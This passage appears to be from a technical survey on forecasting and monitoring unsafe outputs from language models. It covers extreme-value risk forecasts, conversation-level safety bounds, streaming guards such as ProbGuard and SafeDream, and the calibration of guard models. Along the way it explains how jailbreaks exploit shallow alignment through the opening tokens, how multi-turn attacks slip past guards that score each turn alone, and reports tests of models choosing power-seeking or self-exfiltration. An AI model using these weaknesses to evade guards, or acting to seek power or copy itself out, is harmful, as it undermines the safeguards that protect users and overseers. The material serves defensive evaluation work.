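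3. Pair each score with the share of tested prompts at or above it. For the tenth highest of 1,000, this is about 1%.
4. Find a and b by ordinary least squares, then extend the line to 1/n.

The formula implies that −log Q(n) changes by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 tested prompts, the tenth highest risk is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Using only these two points, the forecast continues as follows:

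| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast of the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

The same line also shows how common dangerous prompts are. In this example, about one prompt in 2.6 million has a query risk above 0.1. A third forecast is the chance of at least one unsafe answer when each of n prompts gets one answer:

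1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no prompt stands out. With 20,000 prompts that each have a risk of 0.0001, it is 86%.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Measuring the query risk of so many queries by sampling would have been expensive, so they mostly used two cheaper proxies and checked the approach with a third:

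- The probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. This takes a single forward pass, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, such as an ingredient, given the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but they are relevant only if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. This is the closest to query risk, though it could count a warning that names the ingredient.

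They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, using all the tested queries instead of only the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
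| Highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold (1,000 tested) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 tested) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value fit was better on all three. The log-normal fit mostly reflects ordinary queries, which are little help in predicting the most dangerous ones. Its error on the share of queries above a threshold rose from 3.31 with 100 tested queries to 4.04 with 1,000. It also underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

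An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. One source of error is that the line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual test query can tilt it.

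The check with sampled answers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 answers per query. It included only substances for which no query in a test of 100 had a risk of 0.5 or more. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. The smaller error is encouraging, but it doesn't show that sampling makes the forecasts more accurate, because risks near 1 leave less room for error than risks near one in a billion when error is measured in powers of ten.

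The method also worked on prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself, or copying its own weights or important data elsewhere (self-exfiltration). The average error for the highest probability was 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no tested system prompt had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a forecast is needed, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

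Another test used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one that could produce many queries and an expensive one that could produce fewer but better ones. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In this test, the forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

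Real deployments are much larger than the experiments, which extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 tested queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Such a forecast is hard to check before release, because checking it would require running the billion queries that the method is meant to avoid.

### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues took a simpler approach that needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. They took the 7,725 reworded requests whose query risk they had already estimated and split them at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(r) is the share of evaluation prompts with a query risk of r or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds r is:

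1 − F(r)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts have a risk above 0.1, the chance that at least one of 300 new prompts does too is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Angell and colleagues report that these predictions closely matched the results on the deployment prompts at several risk levels.

The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with 25 rewordings per request, randomly splitting individual prompts would leave almost every request with rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risks for new wordings of requests already in the data it used, but not that it can do so for new kinds of requests. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same part would be a harder test.

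The formula also can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. Above the highest measured risk, F(r) is 1 and the predicted chance is 0, however many prompts arrive. About 2,300 evaluation prompts are therefore little help in estimating the risk of a one-in-a-million prompt. The extreme-value fit can estimate risks above the highest measured one, but it relies on an assumption about the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their own estimates in place of Jones and colleagues' proxies, but they didn't test the combination.

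### Bounds for system prompts and conversations

Developers can also use tested prompts to choose safer instructions for a model. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) compares candidate system prompts by their worst results instead of their average. The developer chooses a measure, such as the toxicity score that 92.5% of answers stay below, and a maximum acceptable value. The software computes an upper bound on the measure for each candidate and keeps only those whose bound is under the maximum. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the candidates it keeps actually stay within the maximum.

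In one test, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries, with a toxicity limit of 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful answers on average exceeded the limit, so the method selected the most helpful prompt whose bounds met it. They stress that the guarantee applies to the population of users, not to any individual. The guarantee also leaves the most toxic 7.5% of answers unrestricted, so it does not cover failures as rare as one in 10,000.

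Risk can also build up over a conversation in which each message looks harmless. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a random conversation leads to a catastrophic answer, such as instructions for a weapon. For each harmful goal, they collected 100 related but less harmful queries and defined several methods for combining them into conversations. They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals.

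The results depend heavily on how the conversations are drawn. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on cybercrime, the median interval was 8.6% to 31.4% when the queries came in random order, with a jailbreak added to about a fifth of them. With the same model and pool of queries, it was 31.8% to 60.7% when a simulated attacker tended to move closer to the harmful goal after each answer and further away after each refusal. Fifty conversations are also too few to establish safety, because the upper limit is 7.1% even if none of them leads to a catastrophic answer.

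Multiplying the safety bounds for single turns gives a bound for a whole conversation, but it weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the guarantee for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a tighter calculation that groups the states of a conversation into modes. It computes separate bounds for staying safe within a mode and for moving safely between modes. The bound for the whole conversation comes from the worst path through the modes.

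### When future prompts differ

All these methods treat the tested prompts as a random sample of future prompts, an assumption that attackers deliberately break. If one prompt in 10,000 has a query risk above 0.5 during testing, the chance of at least one such prompt among the next 1,000 is about 10%. If a working jailbreak then spreads online and prompts using it make up one in 100, that chance is almost 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. Davidov and colleagues' guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal, but only if the calibration data contain sequences from the same kind of attacker.

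Ordinary use changes too, because operators write new system prompts and users try new tasks as models improve. A model update can make the old measurements obsolete even if the prompts stay the same.

Zollo and colleagues measured the effect of one such change. They used ordinary conversations to compute an upper bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity, then applied it to queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The actual median was 0.00083, slightly above the bound. However, the median is a weak test because it does not reflect how toxic the worst half of the answers were.

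The bound was then corrected by giving more weight to tested queries that resembled the new ones. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was nearly 19 times the actual value. The correction also required about 39,000 of the new queries, but not their answers or scores. It can't help with a completely new kind of jailbreak, because no tested query resembles it enough to be given more weight.

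Testers can also search for dangerous prompts, as attackers do. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find prompts too rare to come up in practice, and may miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of attack. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, then using live traffic to update the forecast. Davidov and colleagues are exploring bounds that can be recalibrated as use changes. Both kinds of update can follow gradual changes, but they need examples of the new prompts, so they come too late for the first successful uses of a new jailbreak.

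## Updating the estimate while the answer is being written

Query risk averages over everything the model might write in reply to a prompt. Each token the model writes rules out some of those answers, so an operator can revise the estimate while there is still time to stop the response. The first few tokens usually change the estimate the most.

### What the first tokens settle

Safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. *SafeThinker* (2026) formalizes this as a shift in probability towards refusal words up to some step T₀, after which the model's next-token probabilities are close to what they were before the training. If an answer opens by agreeing to the request, the training does little to make the model refuse later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with identifying this shortcut, which they call shallow alignment. Some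 jailbreaks exploit it by controlling or steering the opening.

The decision can also come later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer. The effect of this training spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that in models that write out their reasoning first, the hidden state at the first reasoning token already closely predicts whether the final response will refuse or comply.

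### Risk after k tokens

The risk after k tokens is the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, given the prompt and the prefix:

C_k = P(judge(y) = unsafe | x, y₁, …, y_k)

At k = 0 there is no prefix, so C₀ is the query risk Q(x). When the answer is complete, C_k is 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 if not. In between, C_k moves up or down, but its average over the prefixes that the model itself would write is always Q(x).

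Suppose a model agrees to a request 2% of the time and refuses otherwise. Answers that open with agreement are unsafe 90% of the time, and those that open with a refusal are unsafe 0.1% of the time. Before the answer begins, the query risk is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.019. After a few tokens show whether the model has agreed or refused, the risk is either 0.9 or 0.001. If an attacker can write the opening, they can make it agree, so the risk is 0.9 from the start.

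A tester can measure C_k by keeping the prefix fixed, sampling many continuations and counting the unsafe ones. That is too slow for live traffic, so researchers train a second model to predict the result.

### ProbGuard

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, train a guard to estimate C_k from the probabilities that the answering model computes at each step. Their training procedure has four steps:

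1. Let the answering model respond to a harmful prompt and stop it after 5 to 15 tokens. The training set has 3,000 such prompts.
2. Sample 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens from that point, at a temperature of 1. CalibEval, a judge model that they trained for this purpose, labels each one. If four of the 16 are unsafe, the training target is 0.25.
3. At each step of the prefix, take the 50 most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Look up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside ProbGuard, and average the 50 vectors using the probabilities as weights.
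4. Train ProbGuard, a version of Qwen3-8B, to predict the target from the prompt and these averaged vectors. The loss is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the sampled share.

To see what the third step adds, suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" with probability 0.67 and "Sure" with 0.33, and the model draws "I". A guard that reads text receives only "I". ProbGuard receives a blend of the two embeddings, which shows that the model had a one-in-three chance of starting with "Sure". However, the blend doesn't show which token the model drew, and ProbGuard can infer that only from the next step's probabilities, so it has no information about the latest draw.

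Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard and 13 other methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, with 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. They measured calibration by comparing each method's estimates with the share of sampled continuations that were unsafe, using the Brier score and ECE, where lower is better. The table gives the scores after ten tokens, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

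| Guard | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (best competitor on average) | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| ProbGuard | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Reduction | 79.6% | 71.9% |

The reductions are smaller, about 70% and 55%, against the best competitor in each combination. ShieldHead, a classifier that reads hidden states, has a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one of the nine combinations (0.094 against 0.099), although the paper says ProbGuard is the best calibrated in all nine.

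ProbGuard also stopped most jailbreaks after ten tokens. Without a defence, six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 54% of the time on one benchmark and 38% on another. With ProbGuard, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either benchmark.

### How far the ProbGuard results go

Most of the 13 competing methods were not designed to predict C_k, which makes them easy to beat. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of at most 0.25, but a linear probe on hidden states did worse, scoring between 0.43 and 0.62. All the training prompts were harmful, so the probe may well be detecting that harmfulness instead of predicting whether the model will comply.

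Later in the paper, Huang and colleagues make a fairer comparison by training a version of ProbGuard on the same targets but with ordinary tokens instead of blended embeddings. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B, this version had a Brier score of 0.0159, compared with 0.0141 for the full method and 0.1151 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its ECE was lower than the full method's. Nearly all of the improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream in that test therefore seems to come from training on sampled continuations, not from the token probabilities. The probabilities helped more on Llama 3 8B, where they lowered the Brier score from 0.0286 to 0.0227.

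The training targets are noisy. With 16 continuations, the standard error of the unsafe share is up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125. Huang and colleagues compared these shares with shares from 128 continuations and found a typical difference of 0.071. The square of this difference, about 0.005, is over a third of ProbGuard's Brier score on the same model and dataset. ProbGuard's estimates may therefore be closer to the true risk than its score suggests, since errors in individual targets partly cancel out during training. But 16 continuations are too few to measure small risks well. If the true risk is 0.01, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 is unsafe.

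The targets also contain the judge's errors. On one dataset, CalibEval wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers and missed 5.6% of unsafe ones. If it made errors at the same rates on the continuations, a prefix with no risk would have an average target of 0.058, and one certain to lead to an unsafe answer would have 0.944. Good calibration here means agreement with CalibEval's judgments, which may differ from people's.

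The paper's largest gap is that it gives no false-positive rate for ProbGuard. It reports false-positive rates only for judges, at 5.8% for CalibEval and 39% to 49% for three general-purpose models. The attack tests contain only harmful requests, so a guard that blocked every answer would get a perfect result. Huang and colleagues set the threshold by maximising F1 on held-out prompts, which makes it unlikely that ProbGuard blocks everything but doesn't show how often it would interrupt harmless answers, such as a recipe or a reply to a nurse's question about overdoses.

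The attack results come from one model, with 100 requests per attack and benchmark. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The pooled result is more reliable: nine of 1,200 attempts succeeded against ProbGuard, compared with 29 against Llama Guard 3. All six attacks predate ProbGuard, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about it and tries to make the first ten tokens look safe.

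It is also unclear how much the prefix improves ProbGuard's estimates. ProbGuard's Brier score improved only from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Huang and colleagues don't report a test with no answer tokens (k = 0), which would show how well the same training works from the prompt alone.

### A forecast after one token

Like the activation probes that read only the prompt, *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes its prediction from hidden states, but it takes them just after the model writes its first token and trains on labels for the finished answer. Three judge models label each answer, and the data include only those on which all three agree.

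ForeSight starts from a model's hidden states, which for Llama 3.1 8B contain 92,160 numbers per prompt. It trains a linear classifier on each layer and keeps the numbers with the largest weights. It then groups numbers that rise and fall together across prompts and averages each group. In one test this left 648 numbers, which a small network turned into a score. Accuracy was 79% with the smaller set and 74% with the full one, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures are accuracies and which are F1 scores.

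ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, but some of these results depend on very few harmful answers. Only nine of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 550 HarmEval prompts were unanimously judged harmful. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the test portion held 94 answers, one of them harmful. ForeSight flagged that answer and one safe one, for an F1 of 83.1 averaged over the harmful and safe classes. A competing classifier apparently labelled every answer safe and had the same accuracy, 98.9%. On CatQA, another benchmark, ForeSight's F1 of 74.5 corresponds to detecting one of three harmful answers.

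The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more informative because that model gave many more harmful answers. ForeSight's F1 ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 across the five datasets. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was only between 42 and 59, so it may do poorly on unfamiliar requests.

They also argue that the first token adds information, because their classifier was less accurate on hidden states from just before it. But they trained the classifier on states from after the first token, so it would probably do worse at any other position. Training a separate classifier on the earlier states would be a better test. The paper reports no calibration measures, so a ForeSight score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% risk.

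### Guards that score every token

A streaming guard rescores the answer after each token as the model writes it. The operator can stop the answer as soon as the score is too high, without holding back the whole text. These guards can also catch answers that turn harmful late, for example when a reply to a harmless question about pesticides drifts into production instructions.

Some streaming guards estimate whether the text is already harmful, which is a different quantity from C_k. If the text so far contains only an agreement to give dangerous instructions, it may break no policy even though C_k is high. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels are "safe" before the point where an answer becomes unsafe and "unsafe" or "controversial" from there on. As Lenin and colleagues describe it, the developers find that point by sampling continuations from every prefix and choosing the earliest prefix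 whose continuations are mostly unsafe. A language model then confirms the choice.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) published *Predict, Don't React* about four months before ProbGuard, and they also keep the sampled shares as targets. Their guard, StreamGuard, reads only text. For each prefix, they sample four continuations from each of four models, and a version of Qwen3Guard judges them. The average covers all four models, so it can be far from C_k for the model that is answering.

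They tested the guards on 813 unsafe answers and counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column gives false alarms on harmless answers from XSTest.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of the continuations | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
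| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, safest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the worst continuation makes the guard quicker but raises more false alarms, because even a fairly safe prefix can have one bad continuation in 16. The test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, since the unsafe sentence was the first one in 91% of cases.

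Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a closed streaming system, are trained to predict the finished answer's label from every prefix. If 5% of the answers that begin with a certain prefix end up unsafe, the score with the lowest average loss for that prefix is 0.05, which is C_k. This weakens the objection by Kavumba and colleagues that the training marks harmless openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the answer ends badly. However, the score equals C_k only if the training answers occur in the same proportions as the model's own. Safety datasets usually contain far more unsafe answers than ordinary traffic, which would make the scores too high.

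Scoring every token also gives a guard many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe token in 10,000 and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 5% of safe 500-token answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore requires two unsafe tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, so it can still catch a very short harmful answer. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so requiring two in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent. *SentGuard* (2026) scores whole sentences instead. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, with an average false-positive rate of 7.4%.

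A guard can also flag an answer early because of the prompt. Lenin and colleagues' first guard tended to classify the prompt instead of the answer, and it often flagged the answer at or near the first token. ForeSight makes a similar mistake when a harmful-sounding prompt gets a safe answer. In both cases, the score is closer to a measure of the prompt's harmfulness than to C_k.

### Scores that accumulate over a conversation

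When an attacker spreads a request over several turns, each turn can score below the threshold even as the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. Lowering the threshold for each turn is a poor solution because false alarms also accumulate. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns independently, it will flag about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations at least once.

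Including earlier turns in the input can reduce both false alarms and missed detections. In a test reported in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector that scored each user message alone flagged 51% of harmless conversations at some point and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. With the user's earlier messages included, the figures fell to 22% and 4.2%.

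Simple rules can also combine the scores of separate turns. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) blocks a request when the combined score reaches 0.7. It adds 0.2 if the risk has risen over at least three turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The second increase alone reaches the threshold, so a user who rewords a harmless question several times could be blocked. *THRD* (2026) refuses every later turn once it has refused one. This stops an attacker from trying again, but a single false alarm ends the conversation.

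SafeDream, a more elaborate system, tries to raise an alarm before the model gives its first harmful answer. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, read the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B before each answer and convert it to a risk score r_t between 0 and 1. They add up the scores with CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + log(r_t / (1 − r_t)) − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A turn that looks riskier than usual raises the total, and a safer one lowers it, though never below 0. If κ is −2 and four turns score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the total rises to 0.6, 1.8, 3.4 and then 5.4. With an alarm threshold of 5, the alarm sounds on the fourth turn even though no turn scored above 0.5.

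If the total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream uses a small network to predict how the model's internal state would change over three more turns. It runs this simulation eight times with messages drawn from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the total rises much more in the simulated attacks than in the harmless simulations, SafeDream raises the alarm early. The simulation uses only vectors, so it doesn't generate any text.

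Yan and colleagues measure how many turns before the first harmful answer SafeDream raises the alarm. On three sets of multi-turn attacks, it was 1.06 to 1.20 turns early on average and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Yan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On the main dataset, the full system was 1.11 turns early, with a false alarm rate of 7.9%. Without the simulation, it was only 0.53 turns early. Without CUSUM, it was 1.49 turns early, but the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%. When the system simulated only attacks, the false alarm rate was 25.6%.

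Whether SafeDream's warning comes early depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Three classifiers labelled every answer, and in the main results an answer counts as harmful if at least two of them label it harmful. If one is enough, the alarm on the main dataset comes 1.53 turns late on average instead of 1.11 turns early. SafeDream beats the other methods under either definition.

The harmless conversations are another weakness. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks, and Yan and colleagues discarded any that a classifier flagged. Real harmless conversations are probably harder to distinguish from attacks, and SafeDream may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Putting the turns in random order lowered its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, so it does rely on how a conversation develops, but it could also rely on style. The conversations were also short, averaging about five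 turns in the main dataset. A CUSUM total will eventually cross its threshold by chance in a long enough harmless conversation, so the false-alarm rate would probably rise with length.

Multi-turn scores can also conflate attempted jailbreaks with successful ones. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user tried one, and others only if the model complied. A detector trained on attempts would give an attacker a high score even if the model refused every time. One trained on successes has to predict the model's behaviour as well as the user's, so its scores may become less accurate after a model update.

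## How well the scores match observed frequencies

An operator who reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% risk relies on the score's calibration, which requires that for every score s:

P(unsafe | score = s) = s

Guard models' scores often do not match observed frequencies. Many models rank items well but give scores too close to 0 or 1. The simplest correction works well only with labelled data that resemble the traffic being scored.

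### Measuring calibration

A test rarely contains enough items with the same score, so testers sort the items into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score against the share of its items that are unsafe. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose 100 prompts score about 0.95 and 80 of them are unsafe. The point lies 0.15 below the diagonal, so the guard is overconfident there. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of items:

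ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |unsafe share in b − average score in b|

If the test also contains 900 prompts that score about 0.05, and 45 of them are unsafe, the gap for those prompts is 0 and the ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. This ECE looks excellent even though the guard is badly miscalibrated in the one bin where an operator would act.

Studies of guard models usually bin predictions by confidence instead, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. Confidence is the probability of the label the guard chose, so a score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence in "safe". With this method, errors in the scores can cancel out. If 80 of 100 prompts scored 0.9 are unsafe and none of 100 prompts scored 0.1 are, both scores are 0.1 too high. But the guard has 90% confidence on all 200 prompts and is right on 180 of them, which is also 90%, so the ECE is 0.

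The Brier score avoids bins. With p for the score and y equal to 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one, it is:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the bin with scores of 0.95, each of the 80 unsafe prompts has a squared error of 0.05² and each of the 20 safe ones has 0.95², for an average of 0.1825. Scoring all 100 at 0.80, the observed frequency, would lower the average to 0.16. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 gap between the score and the observed frequency. The remaining 0.16 can shrink only if the guard gets better at distinguishing the unsafe prompts from the safe ones.

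Expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure how well a guard separates safe items from unsafe ones. On a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, a guard that scores every item 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but is useless. Its Brier score is 0.25.

A guard can also rank prompts perfectly while its scores are far from the observed frequencies. If it scores every safe prompt 0.80 and every unsafe one 0.99, its AUROC is 1. On a test where half the prompts are unsafe, the gap between score and frequency is 0.80 for the safe prompts and 0.01 for the unsafe ones, so the ECE is 0.405. A threshold of 0.9 would classify every prompt correctly, but anyone who read 0.80 as the probability that a prompt is unsafe would be badly misled.

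### The first broad study

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of calibration in guard models. They tested nine guards on 12 datasets, including one of jailbreaks and the answers to them. The table gives ECE in percent. The first two columns are averages over ordinary datasets, and the last two are results from the jailbreak set. A dash marks guards that classify only answers.

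| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 | – | 27.1 |
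| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 | – | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 | – | 12.9 |

The best averages, 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers, are still above the 10% that Liu and colleagues treat as poor. The usual fault was overconfidence, which the paper's appendix reports for six of the nine guards, all except MD-Judge and the two Aegis models. Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

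The averages conceal large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The first Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%.

Jailbreaks made the calibration of prompt scores much worse. The six guards that classify prompts had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 50.8% on jailbreak prompts and 20.5% on the answers to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the answers do.

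WildGuard's reported F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts is hard to reconcile with its reported ECE of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that the guard misclassified at most about 13% of the prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 21 points of the ECE would therefore have to come from underconfidence, which is odd for a guard with mostly extreme scores. Perhaps the two figures are based on different labels or calculations.

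Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answers. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, and Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's answers don't transfer well to others. But each model supplied only 33 to 69 answers, and ECE is biased upwards in small samples. If 60 answers fall evenly into six bins and the guard is right 80% of the time in each, a perfectly calibrated guard would still have an average ECE of about 10%. The largest differences are probably real, but many of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

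### Guards from 2025 and 2026

Newer guards rank items better, but they are not consistently better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table shows six of them. Higher is better for AUPRC, which measures ranking, and lower is better in the other columns. Log loss is the average negative log of the probability the guard gave the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it most.

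| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.873 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.841 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.927 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 0.906 | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.941 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.927 | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Qwen3Guard ranked best of the 13 guards but came eighth on ECE. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as unsafe, so part of its error may reflect a stricter policy than the benchmarks use. Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than its predecessor on every measure. Its log loss is more than twice the 0.69 that a guard would get by scoring everything 0.5, which suggests that some of its wrong scores were close to 0 or 1.

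The averages are lower than in 2024, but that doesn't show that guards have improved, because an ECE from one paper is a poor benchmark for an ECE from another. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' test and 20.6% in this one. On ToxicChat, the figures were 19.8% and 8.0%. The guard hadn't changed, so the difference presumably comes from the input format, the choice of items or the binning.

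LLaDA-Guard computes its score differently from ordinary guards, which predict a label from the text. It hides some of the words and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The score is based on the difference:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe), and P(unsafe | text) = σ(s)

Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model account for the whole text and not just a suspicious phrase. When they revealed prompts a little at a time, ordinary guards' scores often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more smoothly.

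Its lead in calibration is modest. It had the lowest average ECE but was best on only one of the seven datasets, and its ECE on OpenAI's dataset was 16.0%, more than double Llama Guard 3's 7.1%. Lek and colleagues also made the same model predict a label directly, but they reported ranking and F1 for that version and not calibration, so it isn't clear how much the reconstruction helps calibration.

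Operators sometimes use a general-purpose language model as a moderator instead of a guard model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them unsafe, from seven benchmarks. The guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general models, excluding one benchmark that the guards weren't built for and tests on data they had trained on. All six general models were overconfident.

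A low ECE didn't always mean a useful score. OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B (12.7% versus 16.8%), but on the half of the items each model was most confident about, OLMo was wrong on 24.7% and Gemma on 8.4%. ECE can also hide which kind of item a model gets wrong. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

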